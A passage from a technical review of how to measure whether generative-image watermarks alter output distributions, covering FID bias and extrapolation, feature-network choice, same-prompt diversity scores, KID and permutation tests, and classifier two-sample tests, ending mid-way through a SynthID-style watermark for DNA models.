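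Reducing the bias by generating more images takes a lot of compute. Doubling the number of images halves the bias, but the number needed to keep the bias below a fixed level is proportional to d².

### Extrapolating to infinitely many images

Because the leading error has the simple form a/n, a developer can cancel it without knowing a. Split N images into one group of N/3 and another of 2N/3, compute the FID of each, and take

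2 FID(2N/3) − FID(N/3)

The true FID appears twice with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it survives intact. The leading errors are

2 × a/(2N/3) − a/(N/3) = 3a/N − 3a/N = 0

Bińkowski and colleagues' two distributions make a good check because one sample size, 100,000, is twice the other, 50,000. Doubling the FID at 100,000 samples and subtracting the FID at 50,000 gives 2 × 1,128.0 − 1,133.7 = 1,122.3 for the first distribution and 2 × 1,126.4 − 1,136.2 = 1,116.6 for the second. Both results are within two points of the true FIDs, and the ranking is now correct.

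This combination is noisier than a single score. If the variance of an FID score falls as 1/n, the combination has nine times the variance of a single score from all N images, or three times the standard deviation. Chong and Forsyth's FID∞ method adds much less noise. They generate one pool of 50,000 images, compute FID on 15 random subsets ranging from 5,000 images to the whole pool, plot the scores against 1/N, and fit a straight line. The line's value at 1/N = 0 estimates the FID for infinitely many images. Chen and colleagues calculate that this method raises the leading term of the variance by only about a third.

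Chong and Forsyth couldn't check the result against a true FID, so they used the same method to predict the score at 100,000 images from a pool of 50,000, and the predictions were accurate. They also recommend replacing the random seeds with a Sobol sequence, a set of points spread more evenly than random ones. This is unsuitable for testing a seed-based watermark, because the watermark is in how the seeds are drawn, and replacing them would remove it.

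Extrapolation does not remove the bias completely. If the next error term is b/n², the two-group formula leaves −4.5b/N², so it can give a score that is too low. Chen and colleagues tested this with 5,000 artificial features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5. Ordinary FID averaged 37.9. The straight-line extrapolation averaged −9.1 with little variation between runs, although a squared distance cannot be negative.

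No estimator of FID that uses a fixed number of images is unbiased for every distribution. Bińkowski and colleagues proved this with a mixture of two distributions in proportions α and 1 − α. The expected value of any such estimator is a polynomial in α. The true FID contains the mixture's standard deviation, a square root that isn't a polynomial in α, so the two can't agree for every α. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) does have an unbiased estimator, but it measures a different distance. Chong and Forsyth reply that the proof doesn't rule out an FID estimator whose bias is too small to matter.

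### Newer estimators and their results on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues propose two improvements. The first, VALE, fits a curve instead of a straight line, so it can also cancel the 1/n² term and later ones. It gives more weight to large subsets, whose scores are less noisy.

The second, relative Taylor debiasing (RTD), addresses the squaring that causes the bias. Suppose we want h² but can only measure h with random error. Squaring one measurement overestimates h² on average, because the squared error is always positive. We can avoid this bias by multiplying two independent measurements, since their errors are unrelated. RTD roughly estimates the covariance from some of the images, then computes a series of corrections to it by multiplying results from separate groups of images. In theory its error is of order √(d/n), and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

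Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of the seven ImageNet models. Nobody knows the true FID of these models, so they used an RTD score from 300,000 images as the benchmark and tested the methods on the rest. The table gives the average error in FID points.

| Images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE (second order) | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
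| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Extrapolation makes a large difference at 10,000 images, where VALE is about as accurate as FID∞ is with 50,000. RTD is the most accurate at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000, because its rough covariance estimate then uses only about 6,000 images, or three per feature. RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 when Chen and colleagues computed the benchmark from the 300,000 images with ordinary FID or FID∞ instead of RTD, so its lead there doesn't depend on an RTD benchmark.

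None of these tests used fewer than 10,000 images, but many watermarking papers compute FID on 5,000 or fewer. Chong and Forsyth use at least 5,000 images in their smallest subset, so a study with 5,000 images in total has too few to extrapolate. The two-group formula would need at least 15,000 to meet that minimum. VALE works with 10,000 because its subsets can overlap.

### Too few reference images

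Chen and colleagues treat the reference distribution as known, which is reasonable when its statistics come from a very large collection. With a small reference set, sampling error enters from that side too. Bińkowski and colleagues' formula for one Gaussian feature covers both sides. If the two distributions are identical with variance σ², and there are n generated and m reference images, the bias is approximately

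1.5σ² × (1/n + 1/m)

Generating more images shrinks only the first part. With 1,000 real photographs as the reference, the 1/m part remains even if the developer generates a million images. Extrapolating over the number of generated images alone doesn't remove it either, so the result estimates the distance to those 1,000 photographs, not to the population they came from.

When both sets are finite, each subset should contain the same fraction of the generated images and of the reference images. Both errors then grow in the same proportion, and the extrapolation cancels them. When the reference consists of clean output, the developer can generate more of it.

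A small reference set distorts the difference between two FID scores less than it distorts a ratio such as Wang's, because some of the error raises both scores and subtraction removes the part they share.

### Tiny pictures and a network trained on photographs

Inception normally takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, so small grey images must be converted first. *Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* (2026) describes a typical procedure for MNIST, which copies the grey values into the red, green and blue channels and enlarges each image from 32 × 32 to 299 × 299. Each original pixel becomes a smooth patch about nine pixels wide. *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn* (2020) enlarges the digits only to 80 × 80. Inception therefore receives quite different inputs in the two papers, and their FIDs are not comparable.

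Other software details affect FID at any resolution. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) reports that FID is surprisingly sensitive to which copy of Inception-v3 a program loads, because PyTorch and TensorFlow supply versions with different weights. Flaws in resizing also noticeably affect the score.

Even with identical preparation, features learned from photographs may be a poor way to compare digits. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) calls FID potentially less suitable for MNIST for this reason. *Continual Learning of Generative Models with Limited Data* (2021) argues that Inception can't accurately capture what matters in MNIST images because its training data contained no such classes. That paper computes FID from a digit classifier with 99.23 percent accuracy. Bińkowski and colleagues also replaced Inception with a small digit classifier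 for MNIST.

There is little direct evidence on how much the choice of feature extractor changes a study's conclusions. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) recomputed its MNIST results with features from a digit classifier and reached the same conclusions as with ordinary FID. But that paper repeatedly retrained a model on generated data, which may well change the digits more than a watermark would, so the two measures could still disagree about a watermark's effect.

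Features from a digit classifier can also miss changes to the images. The classifier learns to tell a 3 from an 8, which depends little on how thick the strokes are, so a watermark that thickened every stroke might hardly affect its features. A developer working with tiny pictures should compute FID with both Inception and digit-classifier features, and inspect the images if the results disagree. Inception is better suited to small colour photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10, than to digits. These photographs also need enlarging, but they show the kinds of object that Inception learned to recognise.

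### Designing the comparison

The safest design for a watermark study uses three sets of images: watermarked images, an equal number of clean images, and a separate, preferably larger, set of clean images as the reference. The developer computes the FID of each of the first two sets against the reference, keeping the prompts, resizing and copy of Inception the same. The clean set's FID is the clean-versus-clean baseline, like the 4.64 that Yossef and colleagues measured.

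Next, the developer extrapolates both scores, shrinking the reference set along with the other image sets. Extrapolation matters most when the watermark might reduce variety, because the watermarked score would then have a smaller bias, which could hide the loss. The extrapolated baseline is also a check on the method. Its true value is zero, so a result of −0.4 or +0.4 means that errors of about that size remain, and the developer can't support a claim about a watermark effect of 0.2.

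The theory assumes independent images, so subsets need care when several images share a prompt. If a study has ten images for each of 1,000 captions, a half-size subset should keep all the captions and take five images for each. Dropping half the captions would change the mix of subjects, which would affect the scores for a reason unrelated to sample size.

With only a few thousand images, extrapolation is untested and the raw FID score is mostly useful for detecting serious damage. The developer can still state the smallest effect the comparison could have detected.

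## Differences that FID misses however many images are used

Generating more images reduces sampling error, but it can't reveal a difference that FID doesn't measure. FID compares only the means and covariances of features that a single network extracts from the images, and it pools the images for all prompts. Each of these simplifications can hide a change caused by a watermark.

### Different distributions with the same mean and covariance

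Suppose that one feature follows a standard normal distribution in the clean images. In the watermarked images it is always −1 or +1, as if a coin flip decided. Both distributions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so

FID = (0 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0

About 38 percent of the clean values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and none of the watermarked values do. A histogram of a hundred images would reveal the watermark, but FID would be zero even with a billion images. KID also misses it, because its usual version compares moments only up to the third, and those match too.

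Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024), in *Normalizing Flow Based Metric for Image Generation*, give a two-dimensional version, which they credit to an earlier paper on a metric called CMMD. The reference is a round Gaussian, and a mixture of four smaller Gaussians stands in for the generated images. They move the four components steadily apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance fixed. One way to do this is to centre the components at (±a, ±a) and give each a variance of 1 − a² in every direction. The total variance along each axis is then a² + (1 − a²) = 1 for any a between 0 and 1. As a approaches 1, the mixture splits into four tight clusters, with each coordinate equally likely to be near 1 or −1.

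The Fréchet distance and a version corrected for finite-sample bias both stayed at 0 for all six mixtures. Jeevan and colleagues' own metric, D-FLD, gave 0, 0.48, 1.07, 2.35, 6.78 and 11.32. D-FLD trains a normalizing flow on each of the two sets of images and measures how much the two flows disagree. A normalizing flow is a network that can calculate how probable a sample is.

Their follow-up metric, *FLD+* (Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi, 2024), is faster but loses this advantage. It trains one flow, on real images only, and compares the average log-likelihood of generated and real images. The paper uses the same mixture example to argue against FID. But under a Gaussian reference, a point's log-likelihood is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre, so the average depends only on the points' mean and variance. A flow that had learned the reference perfectly would give all of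 those mixtures the same score as an exact copy of the reference.

A real watermark is unlikely to preserve 2,048 means and 2.1 million covariances exactly while changing everything else, but it could more easily make a change that barely affects them. Image generators already achieve good FIDs without fully matching real images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, trained a generator directly to minimise FID and reached 0.72 on ImageNet, while real ImageNet photographs outside the reference set score 1.68. Several other recent generators also score better than the real photographs, yet their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones. The remaining differences could lie in higher moments, in details that Inception doesn't capture, or in both.

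### Pooling images from different prompts

A user who asks for four pictures of a dog cares how much those four differ. FID compares images from all the prompts at once, and most of their variety comes from differences between prompts, so FID can miss a loss of variety among images from the same prompt.

For a single feature, the total variance is the variance between prompts plus the variance within them. Suppose these are 9 and 1, and a watermark halves the second without moving any averages. The pooled variance falls from 10 to 9.5, so

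pooled FID = (√10 − √9.5)² ≈ 0.006

Scoring each prompt separately gives

FID for one prompt = (√1 − √0.5)² ≈ 0.086

which is about 13 times as large. Even if the watermark removed all the variety within prompts, so that each prompt always gave the same picture, the pooled FID would be only about 0.026. These are true values, so extra images would not change them.

Pooling images across prompts can also hide a change almost completely. Suppose the clean model puts the subject of each prompt on the left in half its images and on the right in the rest. A watermark with a fixed key might always put the subject on the left for half the prompts and always on the right for the others. The pooled images would still be half left and half right, but no user would see both layouts for one prompt.

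A study of tissue images shows the same effect, with microscope slides in place of prompts. In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) built two collections of slides with the same overall mix of image tiles. Each slide held one type of tissue in the first collection and equal amounts of two types in the second. The distance between the pooled tiles was 0.026, no more than the baseline. When a network called CHIEF summarised each slide as a single vector, the distance between the two sets of slides was 8.36. The paper calls this a 320-fold increase, but tile features and slide vectors have different scales, so the ratio means little. A second slide-level network showed no increase. Grouping the images therefore helps only if the score for each group captures the property that changed.

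A developer can't easily solve the problem by computing FID for each prompt, because each prompt would need thousands of images. Researchers instead measure same-prompt diversity with scores that compare pairs of images and work with a few dozen images.

### How much same-prompt diversity watermarks remove

One such score is the Vendi score, which *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes as the effective number of distinct samples. To compute it for n images, make an n × n table of the similarities between them, with 1 for each image compared with itself. Divide the table by n and find its eigenvalues λᵢ, which add up to 1. Then

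Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

A set of sixty identical images scores 1, and a set of sixty images with no similarity to each other scores 60. A set made of two groups of thirty scores 2 if the images are identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups.

Yossef and colleagues generated 60 images for each of 60 prompts with a fixed key and compared their Vendi score with that of unwatermarked images. They measured similarity with DINOv2, a vision network trained on unlabeled images. Their own watermark selects images with an encoder fine-tuned from DINOv2, so the test was reasonably likely to detect any loss of variety caused by the selection.

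Gunn and colleagues measured variety among images generated from the same prompt using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a fixed network and compares their features position by position at several layers. Gunn and colleagues generated 100 images for each of ten prompts, computed LPIPS for every pair that shared a prompt, and averaged the results. A higher average means more variety.

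| Watermark | Change in Vendi score (Yossef and colleagues) | Average LPIPS (Gunn and colleagues) | Change in LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7570 | |
| Gaussian Shading | −9.1% | 0.6503 | −14.1% |
| SEAL | −13.2% | | |
| Tree-Ring | +0.4% | 0.7413 | −2.1% |
| Stable Signature | | 0.7313 | −3.4% |
| PRC | | 0.7589 | +0.3% |
| Candidate selection, 8 candidates | −0.5% | | |
| Candidate selection, 16 candidates | −1.2% | | |
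| Candidate selection, 32 candidates | −1.0% | | |

Gaussian Shading loses far more variety than Tree-Ring in both experiments, although Tree-Ring's output was slightly further from the clean model's by FID. A developer who chose between them by FID alone would pick Gaussian Shading, which gives users more repetitive pictures.

The loss of variety is visible in the sets of images that Yang and colleagues show in *T2SMark*. Images made with Gaussian Shading for the same prompt, such as two giraffes in a zoo, share a highly consistent layout. The repeated signs in the seed are the likely cause. When Thietke and colleagues kept the key but changed the signs by drawing a new nonce for each image, the layouts became as varied as without a watermark. SEAL's loss of variety may have a similar cause, because SEAL ties the seed to the caption, which probably makes the seeds for one caption more alike.

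A loss of variety can affect FID, but only weakly and unpredictably. Gesny and Giboulot write that Gaussian Shading's lack of variety has had no observed impact on FID, but the paper they cite for the lack of variety also found a rise in FID.

Small changes in LPIPS are harder to interpret. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* states that LPIPS mainly reflects low-level differences such as colour and texture. It recommends no single measure but notes that DreamSim also captures layout, pose and meaning. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, so the same seeds should still produce the same scenes and layouts, and its 3.4 percent drop in LPIPS must come mostly from how the decoder renders them. Tree-Ring's 2.1 percent drop could also come from texture, which would fit its unchanged Vendi score.

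The Vendi score depends on the network used to measure similarity between images. In a separate experiment, Yossef and colleagues found that clean images for the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.634 with DINOv2 and 0.863 with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. If every pair among sixty images had exactly the average similarity, the Vendi score would be about 8.3 with DINOv2 and 2.6 with CLIP. CLIP is a poor choice for this test because pictures with the same caption are nearly interchangeable under its similarity measure.

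Ten prompts reveal little about how the loss varies with subject, however many images each prompt has. *ShapeMark* instead uses 1,000 COCO prompts with ten images each, keeping the key and message fixed. This gives a more reliable average over prompts, but only 45 image pairs per prompt, so the results for any single prompt are less reliable.

Diversity scores can't replace FID, because they don't measure what the images show. If a watermark turned a set of dog photographs into an equally varied set of cartoons, both Vendi and LPIPS might stay the same.

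### What the feature network leaves out

FID can't detect a change that leaves Inception's features unchanged, and neither can any other distance computed from those features. Inception was trained as a classifier, so its features need not retain details that don't help it classify a picture. Its last pooling layer also averages each feature over the whole picture, which removes much of the information about where things are. This may be one reason why repeated layouts have only a modest effect on FID.

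Bhat and colleagues altered tissue images in 25 ways to measure which changes different networks respond to. For each network, they scaled the resulting Fréchet distances from 0 for the alteration with the least effect to 1 for the one with the most. Inception scored 1 for salt-and-pepper noise, 0.42 for blur, 0.25 for strong JPEG compression and only 0.03 for a shift in hue. UNI2-h, a network trained on tissue images, scored 0.73 for the same compression but 0.06 for blur. A Fréchet distance might therefore miss a watermark that slightly shifts colours if it is computed with Inception, or one that softens edges if it is computed with UNI2-h. The scores could be different for photographs, but a new network is likely to have weaknesses of its own.

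Inception can also react strongly to processing unrelated to the watermark. Jeevan and colleagues cite earlier research that found compression, like resizing, can significantly alter FID. If a developer saves watermarked images as JPEGs and clean ones in a lossless format, the comparison measures the effect of the file format as well as the watermark. Both sets should go through the same compression, ideally at the setting the company's users will get.

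Mild damage can even lower FID. Jeevan and colleagues cite studies in which FID rated noisier images as better than cleaner ones, particularly when there was little noise. Watermarks also change images only mildly, and Heusel and colleagues' original tests did not cover such mild changes.

### Comparisons with human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein et al., 2023) is the best-known comparison of FID with human judgment. Stein and colleagues asked people to tell real images from generated ones and scored each generator by the fraction of wrong answers, called the human error rate. A good metric should rank generators in the same order, with those that fool people most often at the top.

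FID often disagreed with human judgements. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites diffusion models trained on the FFHQ face dataset, whose images people rated as more realistic than FID suggested. Stein and colleagues recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2. But a newer network isn't necessarily better. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) reports that in Stein and colleagues' benchmark, scores based on another network, SimCLRv2, had almost no correlation with human judgements.

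In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana and colleagues (2024) proposed CMMD, which replaces Inception with CLIP and the Fréchet distance with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD doesn't assume that the features are Gaussian. With a suitable kernel, it is zero only if the two feature distributions are equal, so it would detect the four-cluster mixture. CMMD still can't detect a change that doesn't affect the CLIP features.

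Stein and colleagues' benchmark compared different generators, whereas a watermark test compares two versions of one generator. Some of FID's errors could therefore cancel. If FID scores a diffusion model's faces too poorly, for example, the error is probably about the same size with the watermark as without it. The benchmark also doesn't show that DINOv2 or CLIP would detect the small changes a watermark makes.

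### Newer networks and specialised ones

Recent work on image generation has moved towards DINOv2 partly because FID no longer distinguishes between the best models. *GPIC* (2026), a collection of 100 million training images with its own benchmark, uses the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features as its main score. On ImageNet, several generators had a lower FID than 50,000 real photographs held out from the reference set. With DINOv2 features, every generator tested was further from the reference set than the real photographs.

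That advantage may not last if developers train their models to match DINOv2 features. *GPIC* strongly discourages this and requires anyone who does it to disclose it, because the score might then improve even if the images don't. Similarly, if a developer trains a watermark to leave DINOv2 features unchanged, a good DINOv2 score is weak evidence that the watermark leaves the images unchanged.

Yang, Geng and colleagues measure the distance with six networks. Raw distances from different networks can differ by orders of magnitude, so the researchers divide each one by the distance that real validation images get with the same network, then average the six ratios. Real images score 1 by definition. Their best generator scored 1.89, although its FID alone would suggest that it had surpassed real images. A change now goes unnoticed only if it shows up in none of the six networks, but each ratio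 still uses only means and covariances. The coin flip would therefore go unnoticed if it left those unchanged in every network.

For specialised images, Inception can be replaced with a network trained on the subject, but the choice of network can reverse a conclusion. Bhat and colleagues compared Inception with five networks trained on tissue images. Inception placed the generator PixCell closer to real tissue than the generator CytoSyn, while all five specialised networks placed CytoSyn closer. For the same comparison of real images, the raw distances ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 depending on the network, so a score can't be interpreted unless the paper names the network.

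Dividing the scores by each network's baseline, which gives relative FID, made them much easier to compare, while subtracting the baseline hardly helped. Relative FID is useful for this comparison as long as every score uses the same number of images.

The specialised networks matched expert opinion about as well as Inception did. Two pathologists ranked altered versions of tissue images by how similar they looked to the originals. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.95 with Inception's and 0.96 with those of two specialised networks. The alterations were visible changes in staining, focus and compression, so ranking them was easier than judging a faint watermark. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells one of the compression methods tested. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that a specialised network measures similarity more as experts do.

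### What FID is still good for

FID is inexpensive and quick to compute. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* calls such automated scores an essential, reproducible baseline, often indispensable where large human studies are impractical. A developer can compute FID for twenty watermark settings overnight and discard the worst before asking people to look at the images.

FID is also the score that most other papers report. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) relies mainly on DINOv2 but includes FID computed with Inception because it is the standard measure in the field. A shared score lets readers notice when a result is unusual compared with earlier ones from similar experiments.

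FID also responds to many visible faults, including the damage in Heusel and colleagues' photographs and the blur from StegaStamp. Evaluations with newer networks sometimes agree with it. *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching* (2026) repeated an ImageNet evaluation with CLIP features and got results largely consistent with FID. A large rise in FID is therefore a good reason to examine the images, though a small one may be harmless.

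### When FID rises but the images look better

In diffusion models, more denoising steps usually improve the image. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, raised the number of steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 15 to 50 and tracked both FID and ImageReward, a network's prediction of how much people would like an image. ImageReward generally improved. FID also improved when the reference set was one of two collections of faces, but it got worse against COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, which cover many subjects. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, or FID with KID, did not remove this dependence on the reference set.

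Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, looked for the cause by splitting FID into parts. They moved one Gaussian cloud of features onto the other in the way that minimizes the average squared distance moved. They then calculated the average squared movement along any given direction in the feature space. These amounts add up to exactly the FID over 2,048 perpendicular directions, so each direction accounts for a definite share.

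With 50 steps, the FID to COCO was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24 percent of it. Lee and Kim used CLIP to interpret this direction, and the closest match was simplicity of composition, which ranges from cluttered scenes with many objects to clean pictures of a single subject. This direction accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID from extra steps. The generated images were becoming simpler than COCO's photographs, which raises FID even if viewers like the result. The label is only approximate, since the concepts they tried reproduced the direction with a similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

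Most of the watermarking papers that use real photographs take them from COCO. A watermark that made compositions slightly simpler could raise FID to COCO without anyone finding the pictures worse, while one that made them more cluttered could lower FID and appear to improve the model. Lee and Pak suggest a more uniform reference set, such as faces, but that would not represent a service whose users ask for all kinds of pictures.

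Even with clean output as the reference, FID can rise above the baseline without a loss of quality. The developer can split that FID by direction in the same way and inspect the images furthest along the direction that contributes most to it. Those images might be blurred, or they might only have plainer backgrounds.

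## Direct tests of whether two sets of outputs share a distribution

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same distribution. For a watermark, the null hypothesis is that clean and watermarked outputs have the same distribution, and the developer rejects it if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. FID compares only means and covariances. A two-sample test can detect other differences too, but only those that its distance or classifier responds to.

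### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test estimates how large a distance between two sets of outputs could arise by chance. The developer chooses a distance measure and computes it between the clean and watermarked images. A program then pools the images, splits them at random into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance, repeating this many times. If the null hypothesis is true and both sets come from the same distribution, the real split is equivalent to a random one. A real distance larger than nearly all the shuffled ones is therefore evidence that the distributions differ.

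Suppose the program shuffles B times and b of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the real one. Then

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added ones count the real split. With 999 shuffles, of which 11 match or beat the real distance, p is 0.012.

This p-value is valid for any distance, including FID, and any number of images, and it doesn't require the features to be Gaussian. The shuffled sets are the same size as the original sets, so finite-sample bias raises their scores too and isn't mistaken for an effect of the watermark.

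### Maximum mean discrepancy and KID

Kernel tests use a distance that can respond to more than means and covariances. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two outputs are. Let X and X′ be two independent clean outputs, and Y and Y′ two independent watermarked ones. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third is the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are equal, an image resembles the other set as much as its own, and the terms cancel.

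MMD can also be defined as the largest gap in averages that any function in a certain family can produce, where the kernel determines the family. This definition uses the idea behind FID that equal distributions give every function the same average. With a "characteristic" kernel, the family is rich enough that MMD is zero only for equal distributions. Bińkowski and colleagues name the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), as the best-known example. Up to scale, the function that produces the largest gap assigns each image its average similarity to one set minus its average similarity to the other, so a developer can look at the images with extreme values to see what the watermark changed.

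A characteristic kernel guarantees that MMD is nonzero whenever two distributions differ, but it may be far too small to detect. In the coin-flip example that FID missed, a feature is standard normal in clean images and always −1 or +1 in watermarked ones. With a Gaussian kernel of width σ = 1, MMD² is about 0.044. With σ = 5, it drops below 0.00001, so a test would need an enormous sample to detect the difference.

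The Kernel Inception Distance is the squared MMD between Inception features with the kernel

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is 2,048. Bińkowski and colleagues chose a cubic kernel partly to avoid having to tune a width. This kernel is not characteristic, which is why KID misses the coin flip.

### Why a distance can come out negative

An unbiased estimate of MMD² adds the average of the kernel k over all pairs of different images within each set, then subtracts twice its average over pairs with one image from each set. It excludes each image's similarity to itself, which would inflate the within-set averages.

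The simplest kernel, k(x, y) = xy for a single feature, shows the consequence. With m clean and n watermarked images, the estimate works out as

(x̄ − ȳ)² − s_x²/m − s_y²/n

where x̄ and ȳ are the sample means and s_x² and s_y² the sample variances. The subtracted terms are the amount by which sampling error inflates the squared difference on average. Take two clean sets of 100 images, each with standard deviation 1. The correction is 0.02, so if the means happen to differ by 0.1, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01. When there is no true difference, this estimate is negative about 68 percent of the time, and occasional larger positive values bring its average to zero.

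A negative KID means only that the estimated difference is smaller than sampling error usually produces. Although KID can be negative, its estimates average to the true value even for small sets. When Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test photographs of CIFAR-10, KID was essentially zero with 2,000 images, while FID was still large.

They also describe KID estimates as asymptotically normal. This holds when the distributions differ, but when they are equal the estimate is skewed, as in the one-feature example, so a p-value based on a normal curve is least reliable under the null hypothesis. A permutation test avoids this problem and takes little computation, because the program computes the table of similarities once and each shuffle changes only which entries go into which average.

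### Reading PP-Mark's KID scores

*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, 2026) proposed a seed-based watermark with a cryptographic proof, so anyone can check where an image came from. The paper reported KID because the covariance matrix in FID would not have full rank at its sample size.

The table compares PP-Mark with eight other watermarks. RingID and WIND are seed-based methods that build on Tree-Ring, and HiDDeN, InvisMark and TrustMark are post-hoc.

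| Watermark | Watermarked images | KID × 1,000 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PP-Mark | 1,000 | 1.101 | 0.202 |
| Gaussian Shading | 100 | 0.621 | 1.096 |
| Tree-Ring | 100 | −0.090 | 0.922 |
| TrustMark | 100 | −0.174 | 1.001 |
| WIND | 100 | −0.386 | 0.879 |
| Stable Signature | 100 | −0.814 | 0.878 |
| InvisMark | 100 | −0.900 | 0.895 |
| RingID | 100 | −0.989 | 0.701 |
| HiDDeN | 100 | 7.239 | 1.474 |

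Six of the scores are negative, which makes their order meaningless, so RingID's having the lowest score does not show that it is the best method. The six scores are also not independent evidence in the methods' favor. The eight rival methods all used the same 100 pairs of prompt and seed, so a chance feature of those prompts could have pushed many of the scores down together.

PP-Mark's score is more than five standard deviations above zero, while Gaussian Shading's is well within one. This doesn't mean PP-Mark changes images more, because its evaluation used ten times as many images and so has a much smaller standard deviation. If Tree-Ring's true KID were also 1.1, the difference could easily have gone undetected in a test with a standard deviation of 0.9. Ko and Kim warn against fine rankings because the sampling methods differ.

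The standard deviations also measure different things. For PP-Mark, the program drew 20 subsets of 500 from 1,000 images. For the others, it kept the 100 watermarked images fixed and drew 100 reference images from 900 clean ones, 1,000 times. The second procedure omits the variation from generating another 100 watermarked images, so dividing a score by its standard deviation does not give a proper significance test. The table also has no clean-versus-clean baseline.

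We know from PP-Mark's design that it changes the seed. To mark a value, the program adds 4 to a Gaussian number or subtracts 4 from it, then divides by √17 to restore the variance to 1. The marked values cluster around −0.97 and +0.97, with a standard deviation of only 0.24 in each cluster, so one channel of the seed is close to the coin flip. The effect on images still seems small. Bińkowski and colleagues' best GAN for bedroom pictures had a KID of 0.028 to real photographs, about 25 times PP-Mark's 0.0011.

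### Training a network to tell the difference

A classifier can learn which differences to look for, whereas a kernel requires the developer to choose a measure of similarity in advance. The developer trains a network to distinguish clean images from watermarked ones, then tests it on images it has not seen. If the two distributions are equal, no network can have an expected accuracy above 50 percent on an even mixture of clean and watermarked images.

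Gunn and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to distinguish 7,500 watermarked images from 7,500 clean ones. For the PRC watermark, the network slowly reached perfect accuracy on the training images but stayed at 50 percent on the validation images, so it had memorised the training images without learning anything about the watermark. Validation accuracy was perfect for every other scheme they tested, including DwtDct and DwtDctSvd, which changed FID, measured against COCO photographs, by less than 0.2 points in the same paper.

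They also trained the network to separate images made with one key from images made with another, with the same results. This version needs no clean images. If every key gave exactly the clean distribution, images from two keys would be indistinguishable, so success proves that at least one key changes the output distribution. For the other schemes, ResNet18 still quickly learned to detect the watermark well above chance when each image used one of ten keys at random.

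High accuracy proves that the distributions differ, and it even gives a minimum size for the difference. Let P be the clean distribution and Q the watermarked one, and let A be the set of images that a classifier labels "watermarked". On an even mixture, its accuracy is

½Q(A) + ½[1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)]

The largest possible value of Q(A) − P(A) is the total variation distance between P and Q, so the best possible accuracy is ½ plus half that distance. If a network reaches 80 percent accuracy, the distance must be at least 0.6, but 50 percent accuracy gives only a lower bound of 0, which holds for any two distributions.

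The PRC watermark shows that a network can fail to distinguish two very different distributions. The watermark's own detector, which has the key, found every unedited watermarked image at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so the total variation distance under that key is about 0.99 or more. ResNet18 still performed no better than chance. To succeed, it would have had to discover, from pixels alone, products of three signs scattered among 16,384 positions, and networks trained by gradient descent are known to be poor at finding such patterns. Gunn and colleagues also tried several other networks on the PRC watermark. Such experiments support undetectability against ordinary classifiers, but they can't replace a proof.

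A weak classifier misses much simpler changes. *Robust Spectral Watermark for Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) evaluates watermarked tables by whether logistic regression can separate them from real data. Logistic regression on the raw columns separates two sets by a weighted sum of those columns, so it would not detect the coin flip, which a small neural network would easily learn.

The number of held-out images limits the precision. With 3,000 of them, half watermarked, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is

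√(0.5 × 0.5 / 3,000) ≈ 0.009

or 0.9 percentage points. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level then needs an accuracy of about 51.5 percent. This cut-off assumes that the developer uses the held-out images only once. Someone who checks accuracy after each of ten rounds of training and reports the best round will exceed it by luck more than 5 percent of the time.

### When the model's probabilities are known

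Language models assign a probability to every possible next token, so a test can compare samples with the exact distribution they should follow. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) does this for two models that generate DNA, Carbon and GENERator. Each token is a run of six bases, which gives 4,096 possible tokens.

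They used the tournament watermark from SynthID's text version. In each of 30 layers, the key and the preceding four tokens assign every candidate token x a bit g(x), and the layer changes its probability from p(x) to

p′(x) = p(x) × [1 + g(x) − Σ p(y)g(y)]

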